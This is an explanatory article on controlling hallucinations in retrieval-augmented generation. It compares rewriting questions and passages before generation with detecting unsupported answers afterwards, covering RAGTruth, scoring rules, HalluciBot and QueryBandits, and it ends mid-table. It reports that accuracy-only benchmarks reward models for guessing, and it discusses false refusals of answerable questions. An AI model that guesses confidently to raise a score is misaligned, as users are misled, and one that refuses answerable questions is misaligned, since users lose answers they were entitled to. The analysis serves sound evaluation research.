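# Controlling AI Hallucinations: Rewriting Questions and Passages Before Generation versus Detecting Unsupported Answers Afterwards

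## How answers come to be unsupported and how outcomes are counted

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), question-answering software searches for passages of text, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce more of it, writes an answer from them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* that such a system can use recent or specialised material without frequent retraining, and that readers can more easily trace an answer back to its source. RAG reduces invention but does not eliminate it. Even with the right passage in its prompt, a model sometimes produces a statement that the passage contradicts or does not contain, which in this setting is called a hallucination.

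Some engineers try to prevent hallucinations by rewriting the question and the passages before the model reads them. Others let the model answer, run a detector over the finished text, and then refuse, delete or repair whatever fails. Both approaches can reduce the number of false statements that reach users, but so can answering fewer questions, and someone who needed an answer is not obviously better off with a refusal. Whether a safeguard yields accurate answers or just fewer answers depends partly on how it works and partly on how outcomes are counted, which is easy to get wrong.

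### From question to answer

When a user types a question, a search component called the retriever looks through a collection of documents and returns the few passages that match best. Software combines the question and passages into a prompt, the text the model reads, and often adds an instruction to stick to the passages. The model then writes the answer. In *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this process as A = M(q, R′), where q is the question, R′ the retrieved passages, M the model and A the answer. They identify four points at which an engineer can intervene without altering the model: refining the question before search, filtering the passages after search, rewording the prompt that combines the question and passages, and correcting the answer after the model writes it.

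*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model was asked how to prepare to get an ultrasound. The first supplied passage said that 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer advised booking a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures. Both numbers are in the passage, but they describe when 3D ultrasounds work best, not when they produce the best pictures.

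An engineer could have stopped this error at three points. Before search, the system could have rewritten the vague question as "what should a patient do before an ultrasound appointment?", which might have brought back passages about preparation and left out the weeks. Between search and generation, a program could have dropped the passage as off topic, or split its crowded sentence into two separate facts so that the ranges were no longer side by side. After generation, a detector could have compared the advice with the passage and flagged the mismatch, and the system could then have corrected the weeks, cut the line, or refused to answer.

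These chances are not interchangeable. The check at the end can catch the wrong range, but not the larger fault, which is that the user asked how to prepare and was told when to go. A detector that tests only for support will pass a fully supported answer that doesn't address the question. Rewriting can improve what the model reads, but the model may still garble it, and the error will go unnoticed without a later check.

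Zhao and colleagues point out that retrieval may return outdated or irrelevant text, which then misleads the model, so RAG introduces some errors while removing others. Sometimes the collection does not contain the answer at all. The model should then refuse to answer, but it may instead fill the gap with what it absorbed in training.

The terminology in this area is unsettled. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "prevention" only for changes to a model's data and training, and "mitigation" for improving or trimming an answer after the model has produced it. Rewriting a question fits neither definition neatly, though people who build rewriting systems tend to call their work prevention.

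### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied passages and correct if it agrees with the facts, and it can be one without the other. If the ultrasound passage had given the wrong weeks, an answer that copied it would have been faithful but wrong, and a detector that compares answers with passages would not have flagged it. A model can also add something true that the passages lack. Niu and colleagues mention a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards, which may be true even though nothing in the supplied data supports it.

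Their annotators still marked such additions as hallucinations, but tagged the ones that might be true. The tag covers 1,928 of the 14,289 unsupported stretches of text they found (13.5%). For question answering alone, it covers 846 of 2,927 (about 29%). So a system that deletes everything unsupported will sometimes delete good information, and a test that counts unsupported statements will overstate how often users read something false.

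There is still a decent case for strictness. Niu and colleagues argue that models err fairly often on detailed facts, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that after the first stage of training, a model with well-calibrated probabilities should get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, for instance by getting the model to admit when it doesn't know. But much of what people look up in documents is obscure detail, which is where a model's memory is least reliable.

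Unsupported statements come in two main kinds, and Niu and colleagues divide each by severity. A conflict contradicts the passages. In one evident conflict, the source says most of the injured travelled to Kathmandu by road, but the summary says a team airlifted them. In a subtle one, a restaurant that is always crowded becomes a restaurant in a crowded area. Baseless information is absent from the source but does not contradict it. Examples include writing "takeout and delivery" when the business data lists only takeout, and mentioning cooked onions when the recipe just calls for onions.

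In their data, baseless additions far outnumber conflicts, most of all in question answering. This matters for detection because a checker can establish a conflict by finding one sentence that disagrees with the answer, but to establish that an addition is baseless, it has to search all the passages and find no support. That gets harder as the passages get longer.

Other writers call the two kinds intrinsic and extrinsic. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the supplied context and "extrinsic" for output that the context cannot verify. Kalai and colleagues instead define extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the training data or external reality, which makes them failures of correctness. Figures for "extrinsic hallucination" from two papers may therefore measure different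 things.

### The RAGTruth corpus

Researchers still test many of their detectors on RAGTruth, the source of these examples. Niu and colleagues began with 2,965 inputs for three tasks. For question answering, they took 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of web searches, with three passages each. For data-to-text writing, they took 1,033 business records from the review site Yelp and asked for a short overview of each business. The remaining 943 inputs are news articles to summarise. Six models responded to every input, producing 17,790 responses. In the question-answering prompt, Niu and colleagues told the models to rely strictly on the passages and gave them a fixed sentence for declining when the passages lacked the answer.

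Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently read each response and marked the exact words that lacked support. They agreed on whether a response contained anything unsupported in 91.8% of cases, and on which words were unsupported in 78.8%. A third review dealt with large disagreements. Even careful people sometimes disagree about which words are unsupported, which matters when interpreting a detector's low score at locating errors.

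Overall, 43.1% of responses contained at least one unsupported stretch, but the share ranged from 29.1% for question answering and about 30% for news summaries to 68.6% for data-to-text writing. It varied even more between models. On question answering, GPT-4 produced 48 flawed responses out of 989, and the smallest Llama 2 model produced 510. Some of the counts also depend on conventions. In the Yelp task, a blank field means "unknown", but models often treated it as "no". This error accounts for 209 of the 354 unsupported stretches in GPT-4's business overviews.

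All six models date from 2023: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and one model from the French company Mistral. They are too old to choose for a new system today, and their error rates are no guide to those of current models. The corpus is still used because its errors occurred naturally and people labelled them precisely. Many alternatives contain errors that somebody inserted or that a model was told to produce, and these are much easier to detect. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 99.6% on one such benchmark, measured by F1, which combines how many errors a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right. The same approach scored 66 to 69% on benchmarks with natural errors, including RAGTruth.

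In June 2026, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues wrote in *CORTEX* that they knew of no other public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to test detection word by word. Some groups extend the benchmark. *LEMON* (2026) keeps the human labels for responses from three of the old models and uses another language model to label responses from three newer ones. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes another use of the benchmark, in which an automatic judge reads several human-labelled responses to a source before rating a new response to the same source.

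It has weaknesses besides its age. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that each model answered each prompt only once, with some randomness in its choice of words, so a recorded error may be one that the model would usually avoid. The same paper recommends reporting results separately for each task, because error rates differ so much between tasks that a detector might learn to recognize the task instead of the error. The passages are also short, averaging about 1,300 characters per question, against 9,300 in TRIVIA+, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built. However, the human labels in TRIVIA+ cover whole sentences, not single words. The team behind Acurai, a system that rewrites questions and passages, also reports defects in the older dataset's labels.

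### Right, wrong and refused

RAGTruth measures unsupported text, but a user with a question cares whether they get an accurate answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a test of short factual questions, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. We write R, W and F (for refusals) for these counts, out of N questions. Coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, is (R + W)/N. The error rate among answers is W/(R + W), and the share of all questions answered accurately is R/N.

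Any one of these figures can mislead by itself. A system that answers only the question it is surest of and refuses the other 999 can have an error rate of zero among its answers. R/N has the opposite problem, because a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer.

False refusals, meaning refusals of questions the system could have answered accurately, are the hardest to count. The usual shortcut is to identify which questions are answerable, meaning that the available material contains the answer, and count every refusal of those questions. This overcounts false refusals, because the system might have answered some of the questions incorrectly.

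A single score can combine the three outcomes if one is willing to say how bad a wrong answer is. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −L for a wrong one. Suppose a system has probability p of being right on some question. If it answers, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p).

If it refuses, it gets 0. Answering pays only when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

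With L = 1 the system should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With L = 3 the bar rises to 75%, and with L = 9 to 90%. Kalai and colleagues run the calculation the other way. They pick a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

When L = 0, as in a test that reports only accuracy, the bar drops to zero, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. This is the core of Kalai and colleagues' argument about why hallucinations persist. If one model answers "I don't know" whenever it is uncertain, and an otherwise identical model always guesses, the second scores higher on every test of this type, although it is less reliable. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't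 know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to guess when uncertain. Guessing still has the higher expected score when a model uses retrieval and the search finds no clear answer.

The mathematics is close to trivial, as the paper itself says of the proof. The argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. One could still dispute the empirical questions of how much guessing in real models comes from developers chasing these scores and how much would remain if the scores changed. The paper recommends stating the confidence threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests, so that a model can answer or abstain accordingly.

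OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. One abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The second model has slightly higher accuracy even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Under the score above, the first model scores higher if L exceeds about 0.04, so the second is preferable only if wrong answers are considered almost harmless.

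The three-way count is still crude. Kalai and colleagues concede that it ignores how serious an error is, and that longer replies would be better scored by degrees of error. If one false sentence makes a whole reply wrong, a reply with ten true sentences and one false one counts the same as a reply that is entirely invented. This matters for systems that repair answers, because they typically produce a reply with a piece missing.

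### A thousand questions

An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose three versions of a RAG system are given the same 1,000 questions, of which 800 are answerable. The first has no safeguard, the second runs a detector on its answers and refuses to answer when the detector flags one, and the third rewrites questions and passages before the model reads them. "Right" means correct, and no version gets an unanswerable question right by luck.

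| System | Right | Wrong | Refusals | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 620 | 300 | 80 | 92% | 32.6% | 320 | −280 |
| Detection and refusal | 560 | 120 | 320 | 68% | 17.6% | 440 | 200 |
| Rewriting | 700 | 180 | 120 | 88% | 20.5% | 520 | 160 |

Detection and refusal has the lowest error rate among answers, at 17.6% (120 wrong out of 680), compared with 20.5% for rewriting and 32.6% for the bare system. A company that published only this column could truthfully say that its detector had nearly halved the error rate, without mentioning that users get 60 fewer accurate answers than with the bare system. Rewriting gives them 80 more than the bare system and 140 more than the detector.

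If the detector only turns answers into refusals, it withdrew 240 answers, of which 60 (one in four) were right and 180 were wrong. Those 60 are certainly false refusals, and the 80 refusals that the system was already making may contain more. The shortcut of counting every refused answerable question as a false refusal gives a higher figure of at least 120, because there were 320 refusals and only 200 unanswerable questions. Rewriting led to only 120 refusals, so at least 80 unanswerable questions got an answer, and all of those answers are wrong.

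Which system is better depends on L. Rewriting beats the bare system at any L because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The detector beats the bare system when L is above one third. The detector scores 560 − 120L and rewriting scores 700 − 180L, so the detector beats rewriting when L is above about 2.3.

Rewriting gives 200 more answers than the detector, a net increase of 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. These extra answers are 70% accurate, which matches the confidence threshold L/(1 + L) when L is 2.33. Someone who would act on a 70% chance of being right should want them.

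L is presumably small for a question about which film won a prize, but it might be 50 for a question about a drug dose. The score for rewriting turns negative when L reaches about 3.9, and the detector's score turns negative at about 4.7. Above about 4.7, a system that refused all 1,000 questions would score higher than any of the three, so neither safeguard is good enough for the drug question.

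## Rewriting the question before the model answers

A rewritten question can help the retriever find better passages or help the answering model interpret the user's request. Engineers call both uses "query rewriting" and often use the same prompts for them. But the two uses fail in different ways, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

*Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) describes rewriting for search in three formulas. A rewriter M_W turns the question q into one or more search queries, Q* = M_W(q). The retriever M_T uses these to fetch documents, D = M_T(Q*). The answering model M_R then receives the documents with the original question, not the rewritten queries, and produces the answer a = M_R(q ∘ D). If the rewriter garbles the question, the retriever may fetch the wrong passages, but the answering model still receives the user's wording and might detect that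 the passages don't fit.

When a question is rewritten so that the model can interpret it more easily, the model receives the rewrite instead of the original. If the rewriter has changed the meaning, the model will answer a different question, and a detector that checks only whether the answer is supported won't detect the change.

### Seven operations

These invented examples show the usual ways of rewriting a question.

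| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What should I do before an ultrasound? | How should I prepare for an ultrasound? |
| Simplify | My sister, who had hers in March, says I can't eat first, so does an abdominal ultrasound really need fasting? | Do patients need to fast before an abdominal ultrasound? |
| Disambiguate | Does it hurt? (after a question about amniocentesis) | Does amniocentesis hurt? |
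| Expand | Ultrasound preparation | How should a patient prepare for an ultrasound, including food, drink, clothing and medication? |
| Define terms | Who performs a TVUS? | Who performs a TVUS (transvaginal ultrasound, a scan with an internal probe)? |
| Split | Do abdominal and pelvic ultrasounds need the same preparation? | How do patients prepare for an abdominal ultrasound? How do they prepare for a pelvic one? |
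| Draft an answer | How should I prepare for an abdominal ultrasound? | "Patients should not eat for eight hours before an abdominal ultrasound." |

Disambiguating questions is hard to avoid in a conversation, since a search for "does it hurt" will find nothing useful. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, used a model to rewrite each follow-up as a standalone question. The prompt required the model to stay close to the user's wording, introduce no new terms, and leave clear questions unchanged.

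Splitting a question helps search because one passage rarely covers both sides of a comparison. It is also part of the method behind Acurai, which a later section covers.

Drafting an answer before searching can work because questions tend to resemble other questions more than they resemble their own answers. Many retrievers convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose embeddings lie closest to the question's. *The Geometry of Queries* (Yang, Amar and colleagues, 2024) reports the distance from "Where was Queen Elizabeth born?" to several other texts. A passage stating that the former British monarch was born in London, with an unrelated remark about corgis, was 0.32 away. A passage about the Spanish monarch's birth in Madrid was closer, at 0.28, and another question, "Where was the Queen of Spain born?", was closest, at 0.12.

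In HyDE (short for hypothetical document embeddings), a model writes a paragraph that answers the question. The system then searches for real passages that resemble this draft and uses them for the answer. The draft can contain false details and still work if it looks like the right passage, but it may not look like it in a specialised field that the model knows poorly. Yang and colleagues propose the reverse, in which a model writes questions for each document in advance and the system matches the user's question against them. They produced about 4,800 questions from 630 short health articles.

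Search engineers had methods for expanding queries as early as 1971. Gao and colleagues introduced HyDE in 2022. The following year, Ma and colleagues introduced Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, which trains a rewriter without changing the retriever or the answering model. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), Ma and colleagues found that a complex question often makes a poor search query, and that rewriting helps most when the question and the evidence are least alike. Rephrase and Respond, released by Deng and colleagues in 2023, is meant to help the model understand the question rather than to improve search. The model restates the question more fully and then answers it.

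### Training a rewriter

A rewriter that only follows a prompt gets no feedback on whether its rewrites work. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to provide that feedback. The rewriter tries several versions of a question, a program scores each one, and training makes rewrites like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Rewritten questions are usually scored by their search results. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) gives a rewrite between 1 and 2 points if the right passage ranks in the top ten, between 0 and 1 if it ranks from 11th to 100th, and none if it ranks lower. The quality of the final answer does not affect the score.

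Rewriting a question before searching can improve the results considerably. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) reports a rise from 73.84 to 82.10 on nDCG, which is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top. However, rewriters do not work reliably with retrievers they were not trained for. With the same retriever, two rewriters trained for other retrievers cut the score to about 42, although a third raised it to 77.60. In a test with a keyword-based retriever, an untrained rewriter cut the score from 72.90 to 20.01.

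Training may not be necessary. *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting a strong model to draft a passage often matched or beat a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two, by training a model to write better drafts, gave the best results. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting tends to help weak retrievers and hurt strong ones. Every rewriting technique it tested lowered the best retriever's scores. Gains measured with an old retriever could therefore disappear after an upgrade.

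These figures all describe search, but a user benefits only if the answer improves. *Rewrite What Matters* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured that directly. Its rewriter works in three stages, which address the question's language, structure and ambiguities. At each stage it chooses from a fixed set of edits, such as translating the key terms or listing the conditions separately. A second model, which stays fixed during training, then answers the rewritten question, and the rewriter is rewarded only if the answer is right.

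On school mathematics problems in 11 languages, accuracy averaged 73.9% with the rewriter and 65.2% without it. Out of 2,750 problems, rewriting corrected 402 wrong answers and made 110 right ones wrong. This net gain of 292 is 10.6 percentage points, larger than the 8.7-point difference between the averages, possibly because the averages cover three runs. When Qi and colleagues removed the menu and let the rewriter change questions freely, training collapsed and accuracy was 64.9%, about the same as with no rewriting.

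This is decent evidence that a trained rewriter can improve answers, but weak evidence about RAG in English. The mathematics test involves no retrieval, the answers came from a small 2024 model, and just translating every problem into English raised accuracy to 68.7%. Qi and colleagues also ran a reading test that supplies a passage with each question, which is closer to RAG. Average accuracy across ten languages rose from 75.6% to 80.2%, but in English it fell from 91.6% to 91.2%.

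### HalluciBot: predicting errors from the question

If rewriting breaks some questions that were fine, it would help to know in advance which ones need it. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2025) presents HalluciBot, a small classifier built at JPMorgan to predict this without calling the answering model.

They took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and had GPT-3.5 write five rewordings of each. GPT-3.5 then answered all six versions once. If y is the right answer and a_i is the answer to version i, the estimated error rate for the question is

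p = (1/6) × (the number of versions for which a_i ≠ y).

Watson and colleagues labelled a question risky if at least one of the six answers was wrong (p > 0). They trained HalluciBot to predict this label from the question's text and a task-type tag, which shows whether the answering model will get a passage, a list of options, or neither.

The training data is interesting in itself. On questions that came with a passage, GPT-3.5 got all six answers right 83.6% of the time when it saw the same wording six times, but only 69.0% of the time when it saw the original and five rewordings. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.2%. So wording affects accuracy even when the answer is in front of the model, and a typical rewording does slight harm. (The prompt asked for "radically different" rewordings, so gentler ones might do less.)

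HalluciBot's predictions are modestly accurate. On the test questions, it caught 82.6% of the risky ones, and 70.3% of its warnings were right, which gives an F1 of 76.0%. But about 59% of the test questions were risky, so a program that flagged every question would score an F1 of about 74%. The published figures also imply that HalluciBot flagged roughly half of the safe questions. Its training data included questions with supplied passages, but its test set had none, so its accuracy in a RAG system is unknown.

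The paper's abstract reports 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions after rewriting guided by HalluciBot, but a question counts as correct if any of several generated answers is correct. Five random guesses at a four-option question would meet that standard 76% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave at least one correct answer for 91.6% of multiple-choice questions when it answered the original and five unguided rewordings, so 91.6% is a fairer baseline than its ordinary accuracy of about 76%.

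Watson and colleagues also report that guided rewriting moved 30.2% of questions from risky to safe, and that choosing the best of several rewrites moved 50.6%. The system used HalluciBot's scores both to select questions and to confirm that they were better, so neither figure shows that the answering model made fewer mistakes.

### QueryBandits: choosing a rewrite for each question

The same group later studied which rewrite suits which question. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, February 2026) presents QueryBandits, which chooses among five operations: paraphrase, simplify, disambiguate, expand and define terms. GPT-4o carries out the chosen rewrite and then answers the new question. There is no search step, and the score measures correctness, not faithfulness.

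The choice depends on 17 yes-or-no features of the question, which GPT-4o also labels:

- **Structure:** unclear pronouns and multiple subordinate clauses.
- **Situation:** a mismatch between question and task, built-in assumptions, and indirect requests.
- **Vocabulary:** rare words, negation, superlatives, and words with several meanings.
- **Style:** whether the question has a checkable answer, excessive detail, a request for an opinion, and ambiguity.
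- **Content:** a clear goal, explicit constraints, named entities, and a need for specialist knowledge.

A contextual bandit, named after slot machines, learns which rewrite works best for a question with given features. It repeatedly picks one rewrite, sees only that rewrite's reward, and has to divide its tries between rewrites that look good and rewrites it knows little about. The best version uses Thompson sampling. For each rewrite, it estimates how much every feature adds to or subtracts from the reward, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. For a new question, it draws a random set of plausible values for each rewrite, adds up the values for the features the question has, and picks the rewrite with the highest total.

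The payoff, or reward, for an answer is

r = 0.6 s_judge + 0.3 s_fuzzy + 0.1 s_BLEU.

Here s_judge is 1 if GPT-4o considers the answer correct and 0 otherwise, s_fuzzy measures how closely the answer's text matches the reference answer, and s_BLEU measures their overlap in individual words. When Cho and colleagues checked the formula against 1,000 human-labelled answers, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 97% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025), used 100 human-labelled answers.

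The experiment covered 13 question-answering datasets in 16 scenarios of about 1,050 questions each. Average accuracy was reportedly 0.681 with no rewriting. Applying the same rewrite to every question gave 0.682 for paraphrasing or simplifying, 0.661 for disambiguating, 0.658 for defining terms and 0.619 for expanding. Thompson sampling with the 17 features reached 0.766, which is 8.5 percentage points higher than with no rewriting. Cho and colleagues conclude that no single rewrite suits every question and that a system should choose a rewrite for each one.

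### Does the QueryBandits result hold up?

One of the comparison methods, EXP3, casts doubt on that conclusion. It chooses among the same five rewrites without looking at the question, based only on which rewrites have worked well so far. Cho and colleagues presented the questions in random order, so EXP3's accuracy should be roughly a weighted average of the accuracies of the rewrites it uses. It should not beat the best of them except by luck.

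Yet EXP3's reported accuracy is 0.756. Choosing the best fixed rewrite for each of the 16 scenarios with hindsight would give an average of 0.689, and EXP3 beats that rewrite in every scenario. With about 16,800 questions in total, chance would normally move the average by less than 0.01, so luck can't explain a gap of 0.067.

Cho and colleagues give no reason in the main text or appendices. They call EXP3 a strong baseline and take its result to mean that adapting over time helps even without features, but their published figures suggest a different explanation.

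An appendix lists each method's regret, the best reward available on a question minus the reward the method received. Reward plus regret must therefore be the same for every method on the same questions. The next table shows the sum of reported accuracy and regret, averaged over the 16 scenarios. FTPL is another method that ignores the features.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Average regret | Sum |
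|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 0.681 | 0.144 | 0.825 |
| Always paraphrase | 0.682 | 0.143 | 0.825 |
| Always simplify | 0.682 | 0.143 | 0.825 |
| Always disambiguate | 0.661 | 0.165 | 0.826 |
| Always define terms | 0.658 | 0.168 | 0.826 |
| Always expand | 0.619 | 0.207 | 0.826 |
| FTPL | 0.668 | 0.166 | 0.834 |
| EXP3 | 0.756 | 0.163 | 0.919 |
| Thompson sampling with features | 0.766 | 0.153 | 0.919 |

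The sums match the "accuracy" column almost perfectly for the six fixed policies, which suggests that the column is really average reward. For EXP3 and Thompson sampling, the sums are too high by about 0.094. In some scenarios the sum for Thompson sampling even exceeds 1, although no reward can be greater than 1.

The extra 0.094 probably comes from a bonus for variety. Cho and colleagues also report an "exploration-adjusted" reward, r + 0.1H, where H runs from 0 for a method that always picks the same rewrite to 1 for one that uses all five equally. The bonus would add nothing for a fixed policy and just under 0.1 per question for a method that spreads its choices almost evenly. FTPL's small excess would be expected if it nearly always settles on one rewrite.

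Using regret to remove the bonus leaves Thompson sampling at about 0.67 and EXP3 at about 0.66. The five fixed rewrites also average 0.66, so EXP3 would do about as well as picking one of them at random. The 17 features would add about 0.01, not enough to beat leaving the question unchanged.

The win rates support the same conclusion. Each of the five rewrites, when applied to every question, earns a higher reward than the original wording on between 27.2% and 50.1% of questions. A method that chooses among them without considering the question can't win on 86.5%, as EXP3 reportedly does, but a bonus of nearly 0.1 would turn many ties into wins. Thompson sampling's win rate of 87.5%, the main reported result, is only one percentage point higher than EXP3's.

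This is an inference from the published tables, and confirming it would require the question-by-question results. Until someone checks those, the 8.5-point gain is poor evidence that choosing a rewrite makes answers more accurate.

The way Cho and colleagues selected the questions is a separate problem. They kept a question only if GPT-4o answered the original wording correctly and got between one and three of five rewordings wrong. This excludes questions that GPT-4o gets right however they are phrased, and questions that it can't answer at all. Wording matters most for the questions that remain, so even a real gain on this set would overstate the benefit for ordinary users.

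Rewriting rarely improved accuracy on questions in their original wording. When Cho and colleagues added a "no rewrite" option for these questions, the feature-based methods quickly settled on it. They suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the benchmark questions, so any change of wording removed an advantage. This is plausible, but benchmark questions also tend to be clear, which leaves little for a rewrite to improve. Testing new questions from real users that no model has seen could separate the two explanations.

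### How rewriting goes wrong

Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, had a small model rewrite search questions for three collections and measured the change in nDCG, which scores how well results are ranked. Scores rose by 5.1% for COVID-19 research, though that collection had only 50 questions. The rewriter often replaced outdated names there, such as "2019-nCOV", with the name the papers use. Scores did not change significantly for scientific claims and fell by 9.0% for personal finance questions.

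Kotte read the 20 financial questions that rewriting harmed most and found several kinds of error. In one question, the rewriter replaced "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" (an American retirement account) with "rollover stock". The relevant document, which uses "transfer" throughout, dropped out of the top ten. The two words also describe different procedures under US tax rules. Another user asked how "taking over payments" works, and the rewriter added "in e-commerce platforms", which had nothing to do with the question. It also narrowed a question about printing 1099 tax forms to one variant, the 1099-NEC.

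Stricter instructions help somewhat. With the original prompt, 35.3% of the financial questions got worse search results after rewriting. A prompt that told the model to preserve technical terms and add no constraints cut this to 23.6%, while one that let it expand freely raised it to 42.4%. Kotte also tried to predict which rewrites would worsen the results and kept the original wording in those cases. Across the three collections, this scored 0.563, compared with 0.556 for never rewriting. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the predictor used information about the correct documents that a live system would not have.

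Shortening a question can remove a condition that matters. Suppose a user asks which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy for someone allergic to penicillin, and the rewriter shortens this to "Which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy?" The retriever may well return a passage that recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. If the answering model receives only the short version, it can give a dangerous answer that the passage fully supports. If the system uses the short version only to search, the model still receives the full question, including the allergy, though the retrieved passages may not cover alternatives.

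Small losses can also grow in systems that search several times for one answer. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) examined questions that people had reworded, keeping most of the meaning but making them much shorter and often leaving out useful cues. The system's follow-up searches stayed close to the question at first, but at the third step they began to drift and miss the documents they needed. After that, the final answer rarely recovered.

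Rewriting may also make it harder for a system to detect that it has no answer. In the DeclineCraft study, covered in a later section, rewriting combined with reranking reduced correct refusals.

Questions with false premises are hard to rewrite because both obvious approaches can mislead the user. One of Cho and colleagues' examples is "Who is the musician that developed neural networks?" A faithful paraphrase, such as "Which musician invented neural networks?", keeps the mistake and can lead the model to supply a name. If the rewriter drops the musician and asks "Who developed neural networks?", the answer may be accurate, but the user could think that the person named is a musician. The system should tell the user that the premise is wrong, and it can do that only if the rewriter leaves the premise visible or flags it.

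False premises are hard to detect. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) describes a method that converts questions into a logical form before checking them. When one of its systems used the original wording instead, it was 91.11% accurate but caught only 37.78% of the false premises. Its high accuracy came from the questions with sound premises. A checker can also flag a sound question by mistake. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of a question's assumptions worsens performance on general question answering.

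## Filtering, compressing and rewriting the passages

The system can also change the retrieved passages before the model reads them. Engineers compress passages partly because shorter prompts cost less and run faster. The wording and arrangement of the passages also affect the answer, even when the facts stay the same.

### The same facts, different answers

Irrelevant text does the most harm when it looks relevant. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question with one irrelevant passage and told them to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. They define the passage's distracting effect as

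1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage),

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. They then placed irrelevant passages beside the right one. A passage with an effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, which a model wrote for the test, says many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, a small model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

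The way a passage is written affects accuracy when sources conflict. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Align Documents to Questions*, gave Llama-3-8B a correct retrieved passage and an incorrect one written by a model. Rewriting the correct passage to address the question directly raised accuracy from 19.4% to 77.4%. The test is adversarial, so gains in ordinary use would be much smaller. Rewriting a wrong passage this way would presumably make it more persuasive too.

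Where evidence appears in the input also matters. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that models often ignore evidence in the middle of long inputs. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) inserted the answer into rewritten passages that lacked it. Putting "Note:" and the answer at the start improved the results in 10 of 12 experiments, while putting the answer alone halfway through made them worse in 9 of 12. The missing "Note:" may explain some of the difference, since an unlabelled answer between two sentences is confusing anywhere in a passage.

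Some compressors delete individual words and leave broken sentences. *EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) tested several on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Google's Gemma-2-9B got 34.6% right with the full text and 25.0% after LLMLingua-2 had cut it to about a fifth of its length. With LongLLMLingua, which also deletes words but takes the question into account, Gemma got 31.8% right at a similar length. The loss with LLMLingua-2 therefore probably comes more from deleting the wrong words than from bad grammar.

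### Six ways to change a passage

Several early methods appeared within about three months in late 2023. FILCO trains a model to filter out unhelpful text. RECOMP trains one compressor to select sentences and another to write summaries. In System 2 Attention, a model rewrites its prompt without the irrelevant material and then answers from the new version. Chain-of-Note has the model write a note on each passage before it answers. Proposition-level retrieval splits documents into single statements and searches those.

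This invented passage illustrates how the methods differ: "Northside Clinic began testing a booking app in March. In a pilot of 12 users, it cut the average wait from 40 minutes to 25. The projected saving from a full rollout is £90,000 a year." A user asks whether the app shortens waits.

| Method | What the answering model might read | Main cost | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
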